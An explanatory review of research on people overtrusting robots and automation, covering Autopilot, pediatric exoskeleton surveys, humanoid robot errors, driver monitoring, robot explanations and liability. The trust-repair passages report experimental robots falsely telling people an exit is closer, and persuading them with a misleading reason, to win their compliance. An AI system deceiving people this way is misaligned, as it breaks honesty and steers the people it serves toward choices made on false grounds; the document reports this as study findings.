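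Fear of driverless cars is undertrust only if the cars would have served people better. If so, undertrust in driverless cars can easily coexist with overtrust in partial automation. Most people learn about driverless cars from the news, which covers crashes but not uneventful trips, so failure seems more common than it is. Tesla owners learn about Autopilot mainly by using it, and because nearly all their trips are uneventful, failure seems rarer than it is. The two groups also differ from the start, because people who distrust automation are less likely to buy it. One person can make both mistakes, by refusing a driverless taxi and then looking at a phone while Autopilot steers. Woods concedes that people sometimes rely too much on machines, including ones they distrusted at first.

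### Why children and parents may be at risk

The person who accepts the risk of a healthcare robot is often someone other than the person it could hurt. In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017) argue that children have too little experience to judge the dangers of a complex device, and that their parents may be too busy to study its limits or too invested in it as a possible cure.

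The authors worry most about robots that move from the clinic to the home. A child wearing a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer move, would probably not climb stairs in a hospital. At home, the child may encounter stairs, uneven floors and rain with no therapist present. Clinics can require a parent to stay in the room, but nobody can enforce that rule in a house, and constant supervision might make the device too much trouble to use. Keeping exoskeletons in clinics would avoid these dangers but sacrifice much of their benefit.

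Parents might let a child wearing an exoskeleton climb a jungle gym because they believe the device will prevent a fall, though it has no such function. They might also let a robot coach continue an exercise session despite signs of distress because they assume the robot will stop when necessary.

### The survey of parents

In *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018) surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities. They recruited the parents through Facebook groups and collected all the answers online in two days in January 2017. The children were aged 1 to 22, with an average age of just under 9. The main question was how much parents would trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing an exoskeleton.

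| Answer | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Very concerned | 4% |
| Somewhat concerned | 12% |
| Some concern, but would also trust my child | 22% |
| Would typically trust my child | 53% |
| Would completely trust my child | 9% |

More than 62% chose one of the last two answers. Exoskeletons at the time could provide only limited help with slow walking in controlled conditions, and one manufacturer warned users against using stairs. When the researchers asked what children would try to do in an exoskeleton, 59 parents chose running, 27 climbing and 16 jumping. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that parents seem to expect protection that the device cannot provide.

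The answers don't quite support that conclusion. The main question was about trust in the child, as the authors acknowledge, and a parent may trust a careful child to stay off the stairs. The authors also suggest that parents accept more risk for child and machine together than for the child alone, but they didn't ask about the child alone. A parent who expects a child to try climbing has not agreed to it, and may plan to stay close for that reason. One parent wrote that the device might give her daughter "false confidence".

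The sample is another problem. About three-quarters of the respondents were men, and two-thirds had advanced degrees. Three-quarters said their child had already used an exoskeleton, a surprisingly high share for such expensive equipment. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not rule out that some people answered more than once.

*Trust and pediatric exoskeletons* (2020), a follow-up with 78 clinicians by Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues, found much more caution. Of the clinicians, 57% were somewhat or very concerned that a child might not use an exoskeleton safely outside the clinic, while 16% of parents gave similar answers about risky situations. The questions differed, and parents were thinking of their own child while clinicians had to generalize. Even if the gap is real, it does not show whether parents overtrust the device or clinicians underestimate what particular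 children can do.

Surveys like these can help someone plan training because they show what people say they expect and where groups disagree, but they can't show whether a parent who reports trust would leave the room while a child practiced on the stairs. Researchers would have to observe families using the devices at home to find that out, and compare what the parents believed about falls with how often falls happened.

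## Proposed remedies and who is responsible for them

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard recommend four ways to reduce overtrust. Designers should, at least in some cases, avoid features that make a machine seem human. Machines should monitor the user's state, make clear how they work and fail, and warn when they are unsure of what lies ahead. The authors offer these as directions for design and research, and report no tests of them. Other studies, several of them by Wagner, bear on each recommendation, and some of the results raise problems for the essay.

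### Avoiding human-like features

Wagner and his coauthors worry that people expect a human-like machine to respond as a person would because it feels familiar. Someone who sees a robot nod may assume that it has understood, and so underestimate the chance that it will fail. A less human-like machine would give people less reason to make that assumption.

Participants in the UC Merced study followed a humanoid robot more often than a non-humanoid one, which supports this advice. But Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, found that a human-like manner can be a disadvantage for a robot once it starts making mistakes. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half the men, and said the same things without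 moving to the rest.

The men chatted with Pepper and then made decisions with it, such as which item would be most useful on a desert island. Pepper argued for an option the man had not chosen, and the researchers recorded how often he switched. Its arguments made sense in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. Its influence then fell by more than half, and trust in both versions dropped sharply, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*.

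The evidence that the expressive robot lost more is weaker than that title suggests. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), an account for general readers by four of the same researchers, reports that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. Expressiveness changed how the men's brains handled the errors. With the expressive robot only, more closely linked activity in two frontal brain areas predicted higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. This analysis was exploratory, and about 25 men per group is a small sample for it.

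The two studies may both be right. The Merced researchers compared robot bodies in a frightening emergency, while the men talked calmly with Pepper, which had the same body throughout, and could hear that its arguments were bad. A human-like manner may make people quicker both to rely on a robot and to stop relying on it after an obvious mistake. The second effect would help little with the failures that make overtrust dangerous, because people often don't notice them until too late.

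Plain design also has drawbacks. Wagner reports that, of the designs his group tested, a robot with a display and several arms gave evacuees the clearest directions. Removing the arms might make the robot seem less human but leave people less sure where to go. A plain shape would not stop people from treating a robot as alive, either. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, cite research in which people attributed feelings and intentions to a moving stick.

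In *Overtrusting robots*, a 2021 research agenda, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues call the advice to avoid human-like design "too simplistic". Some people overtrust machines because they think machines are objective and don't make mistakes, and a more human-like robot might remind them that it can be wrong. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard leave room for this by limiting their advice to "some cases", but they don't specify which cases.

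### Monitoring the person

The essay's second proposal is that some machines should recognize whether their user is distracted, is a child or has an impairment that adds to the risk. For example, a car that detects a small child alone inside could monitor the cabin temperature and alert an adult.

Monitoring can reduce the danger without correcting anyone's beliefs. A driver who looks up when the car beeps may still think the car almost never fails. But watching the road makes the driver more likely to catch a failure, so the actual risk falls toward the driver's low estimate. Monitoring can help whether the driver looked away because of overtrust or ordinary distraction.

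Some driver-monitoring systems already in use sense whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, rates these safeguards. To earn its top rating, a system must track both gaze and hands and give visual and audible warnings, according to IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*. The warnings must also escalate, and the automation must switch off if the driver unfastens the seat belt, as PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) describes.

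No system earned that rating in the first round, which IIHS published in March 2024. CollisionWeek (2024) reports that of 14 systems, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Alexandra Mueller, who led the work, says in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road, and that many reminders came too late or were too weak. The ratings cover the design of the safeguards, so they do not show how many crashes a better system would prevent.

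Checking a driver's hands is a poor way to measure attention, as the 2016 Florida crash suggests. A camera is better, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and sunglasses may hide the eyes. If the system misses a lapse, the driver may take the lack of a warning as reassurance. Drivers who are prompted when they are already paying attention may learn to ignore the system or look for a way to defeat it. A machine could also mistake a short adult for a child, and many impairments are invisible. Wagner and his coauthors concede that a machine's predictions about people can be wrong.

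They do not discuss privacy, although this proposal needs more personal data than the others. A camera that checks whether a driver is tired also films the driver's face, and a machine that detects impairments collects medical information. An insurer or employer might want both. People may not know when a robot is watching them because, as Berzuk and colleagues point out, it can close its eyes and keep observing through cameras elsewhere on its body. In his 2021 paper, Wagner calls for technology that would let rescuers watch an emergency through a robot while protecting the privacy of the people it films.

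### Explaining how the machine works and fails

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard argue that people need a chance to learn how a robot may fail. A car could tell its driver which situations it handles badly or has rarely encountered. If the driver remembers this, their estimate of the chance of failure should rise in those situations and stay low elsewhere, as calibrated trust requires.

But an explanation can also persuade. Nayyar and colleagues tested this in the simulated office with the crowd, using a robot that had already made an error. They showed each of four messages to about 60 people and compared the results with those of the earlier group, who had seen no message.

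| What the robot's message contained | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| An invitation to follow, with no reason | 22% |
| The reason that it was a robot | 25% |
| The reason that it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| The reason that it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The two most persuasive messages did significantly better than no message, and the claim about the closest exit also did better than the bare invitation. The other differences could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an empty reason ("because I am a robot") works better than giving no reason. The most effective message was misleading, because both exits were equally far away.

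In a second experiment, a long explanation that mentioned the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded no more people than a short one and delayed them by about seven and a half seconds. Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations may cause people to trust robots too much.

These messages gave people reasons to follow the robot. None described a weakness, so the experiments did not test what the essay proposes. A company that sells robots may well prefer messages of this kind.

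Apologies and promises raise a similar problem. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner studied 319 people in another simulated office. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. An alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another about as far away. After a direct trip, 71% followed the robot, compared with 24% after a roundabout one.

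For other groups, the robot took the roundabout route and then tried to repair trust. An apology or a promise to do better had no significant effect right after the detour, but when the robot offered one during the emergency, people followed it about as often as if it had made no mistake. Falsely telling them "This exit is closer" also worked, and the participants did not check whether it was true.

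The effect of timing is better established for promises than for apologies, because the difference between early and late apologies was not statistically significant. The researchers also excluded people who could not identify the robot's message afterward, so the results cover only those who had noticed it. They suggest that a promise about "this time" may sound more definite than one about "next time". They advise that a robot should wait to apologize until it next needs the person's trust.

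An apology or promise can restore trust in a robot without making it better at finding exits. Suppose a robot gets lost on half of its trips, and a person who has watched it correctly estimates that rate. If a well-timed promise lowers the estimate to 10%, the person now overtrusts the robot. If engineers had fixed the fault in the meantime, the same promise would correct an outdated belief. Trust repair therefore helps people only when the robot has improved or its mistake was rare.

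Even an honest explanation may not prevent overtrust. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people respond to social robots partly by instinct, and may be unable to resist a robot's influence even when they understand it. Their argument is mainly legal and ethical, but it fits the fire experiment, where most people followed the robot even though they knew it had broken down. There may also be no time to explain during an emergency. In 2021 Wagner advised designers not to have evacuation robots give long explanations, so people would have to learn about a robot's weaknesses beforehand, perhaps in a fire drill.

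### Warning of uncertainty

The essay's final proposal is an alert that warns drivers of difficult situations ahead, such as left turns, and suggests that they switch off the automation. The alert would raise drivers' estimate of the risk when it is high, without making them fear the system all the time.

However, the authors expect drivers' attention to drift. An alert helps distracted drivers only if they have time to look up, understand the situation and act. At 70 mph, a car travels about 100 feet every second. The car may be able to warn of a left turn a mile ahead, but it can't give that much notice of a truck pulling across the road. Aroyo and colleagues note that drivers may have only a couple of seconds, or a fraction of a second, to take over in an emergency. Citing cognitive research, they call it unrealistic to expect drivers to react properly in that time.

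The car must also be able to detect its own uncertainty. In the 2016 crash, Autopilot never registered the truck, so an alert of this kind would probably not have sounded. A driver who relies on warnings could be even less ready for such a failure than one who never had them.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and warns the driver before nine out of ten such mistakes. If it also gives a false warning every 100 miles, the driver will hear more than 100 false warnings for each useful one, and will probably stop responding. The manufacturer could make the warning system less sensitive, but then it would miss more real mistakes.

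### Wagner's project on preventing overtrust

Wagner has since begun a project, "No Time to Explain", on emergencies that leave little time for explanation. It has $500,000 from the National Science Foundation and runs from June 2021 to May 2027, according to Penn State's *CAREER* page. The project aims to find out what leads people to trust a robot too much, enable robots to recognize when someone is doing so, and develop commands and explanations that correct this overtrust.

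Recognizing overtrust may be the hardest part, because a person who follows a robot for good reasons looks much like one who overtrusts it. The robot would have to compare the person's confidence with its own chance of being wrong, and a lost robot may not detect that it is lost. If it does, it may not need to persuade anyone, since shutting down was enough in the Merced study. Wagner also plans to develop behaviors that let a robot assert authority. These could get people out of a building faster but also make them more likely to follow a robot that is wrong.

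Penn State's project page lists no results. Wagner's other work in this period has mostly measured overtrust. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's work on virtual evacuations, and Wagner's later experiments measured how often people followed robots or deferred to them. None of those experiments tested a robot that detects and then reduces overtrust.

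### Who is responsible

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard write that designers, users and others must keep checking whether a robot deserves trust. They address their recommendations mainly to designers and do not settle who should pay when someone gets hurt.

In the 2016 Georgia Tech Research Institute press release, Howard says that when robots are in situations that evoke trust, roboticists should design them to reduce that trust if it harms people. This would be hard for manufacturers, who would sometimes have to make a product less persuasive and accept that people may use it less. She assigns no duty there to users or regulators. Leaving users out makes sense if they may follow a robot they have just seen fail, as volunteers did in the fire experiment.

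Wagner argues in a 2021 paper that before developers deploy an evacuation robot, they must show that it will do no harm, such as directing people toward danger or blocking an exit. He rejects the excuse that an untested robot is better than nothing. Woods, who would judge a machine against whatever it replaces, might disagree. His test would favor using a robot that saved ten people for each one it led into danger, but Wagner's principle, read literally, would not. Wagner also expects these robots to need annual tests, because one with an old map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. Whoever runs the building would presumably be responsible for those tests.

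Wagner would allow a robot to order people to evacuate, since many ignore alarms. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot might also withhold distressing news, such as a relative's death, but Wagner considers threats and the general use of lies likely to be unethical. By that standard, a robot should not falsely claim that its exit is closer. He also suggests that robots may need to imitate the commanding presence of human rescuers, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's advice to avoid human-like features.

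Borenstein and the ethicists Joseph Herkert and Keith Miller argue that engineers and policymakers should consider how self-driving cars affect one another and the roads they share, rather than looking only at individual cars. They also recommend principles under which everyone who designs, deploys or knowingly uses a computing system shares moral responsibility for it, and no one's responsibility shrinks because others are involved. Legal damages, by contrast, can be divided, as when the Florida jury assigned Tesla only part of the blame.

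Aroyo and colleagues write that where liability depends on fault, a driver who stops watching the road may be to blame. Belgium's highway code, for instance, requires drivers to have their vehicle under control at all times. But they doubt that people can take over in a split second, so they favor considering rules under which victims would not have to prove fault.

Another option is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer that advertises its system's safety raises those expectations, which may increase its own liability. The same reasoning could apply to product names, since IIHS notes that some imply a car can drive itself.

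Aroyo and colleagues also want regulators to certify machines carefully, and want lawmakers and judges to learn how the machines work. They propose user manuals that describe overtrust as a safety risk, and ask whether passengers in autonomous vehicles should need special training and a license. They acknowledge that researchers still need to establish whether liability makes companies more careful.

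Training is more practical for some users than for others. A car owner can take a course, but a visitor in a burning building may never have seen the robot before, and a young child can't be expected to judge an exoskeleton's limits. Even a trained driver sees only one car's failures, while the manufacturer can collect reports from every car it has sold and learn much more about how often they fail.
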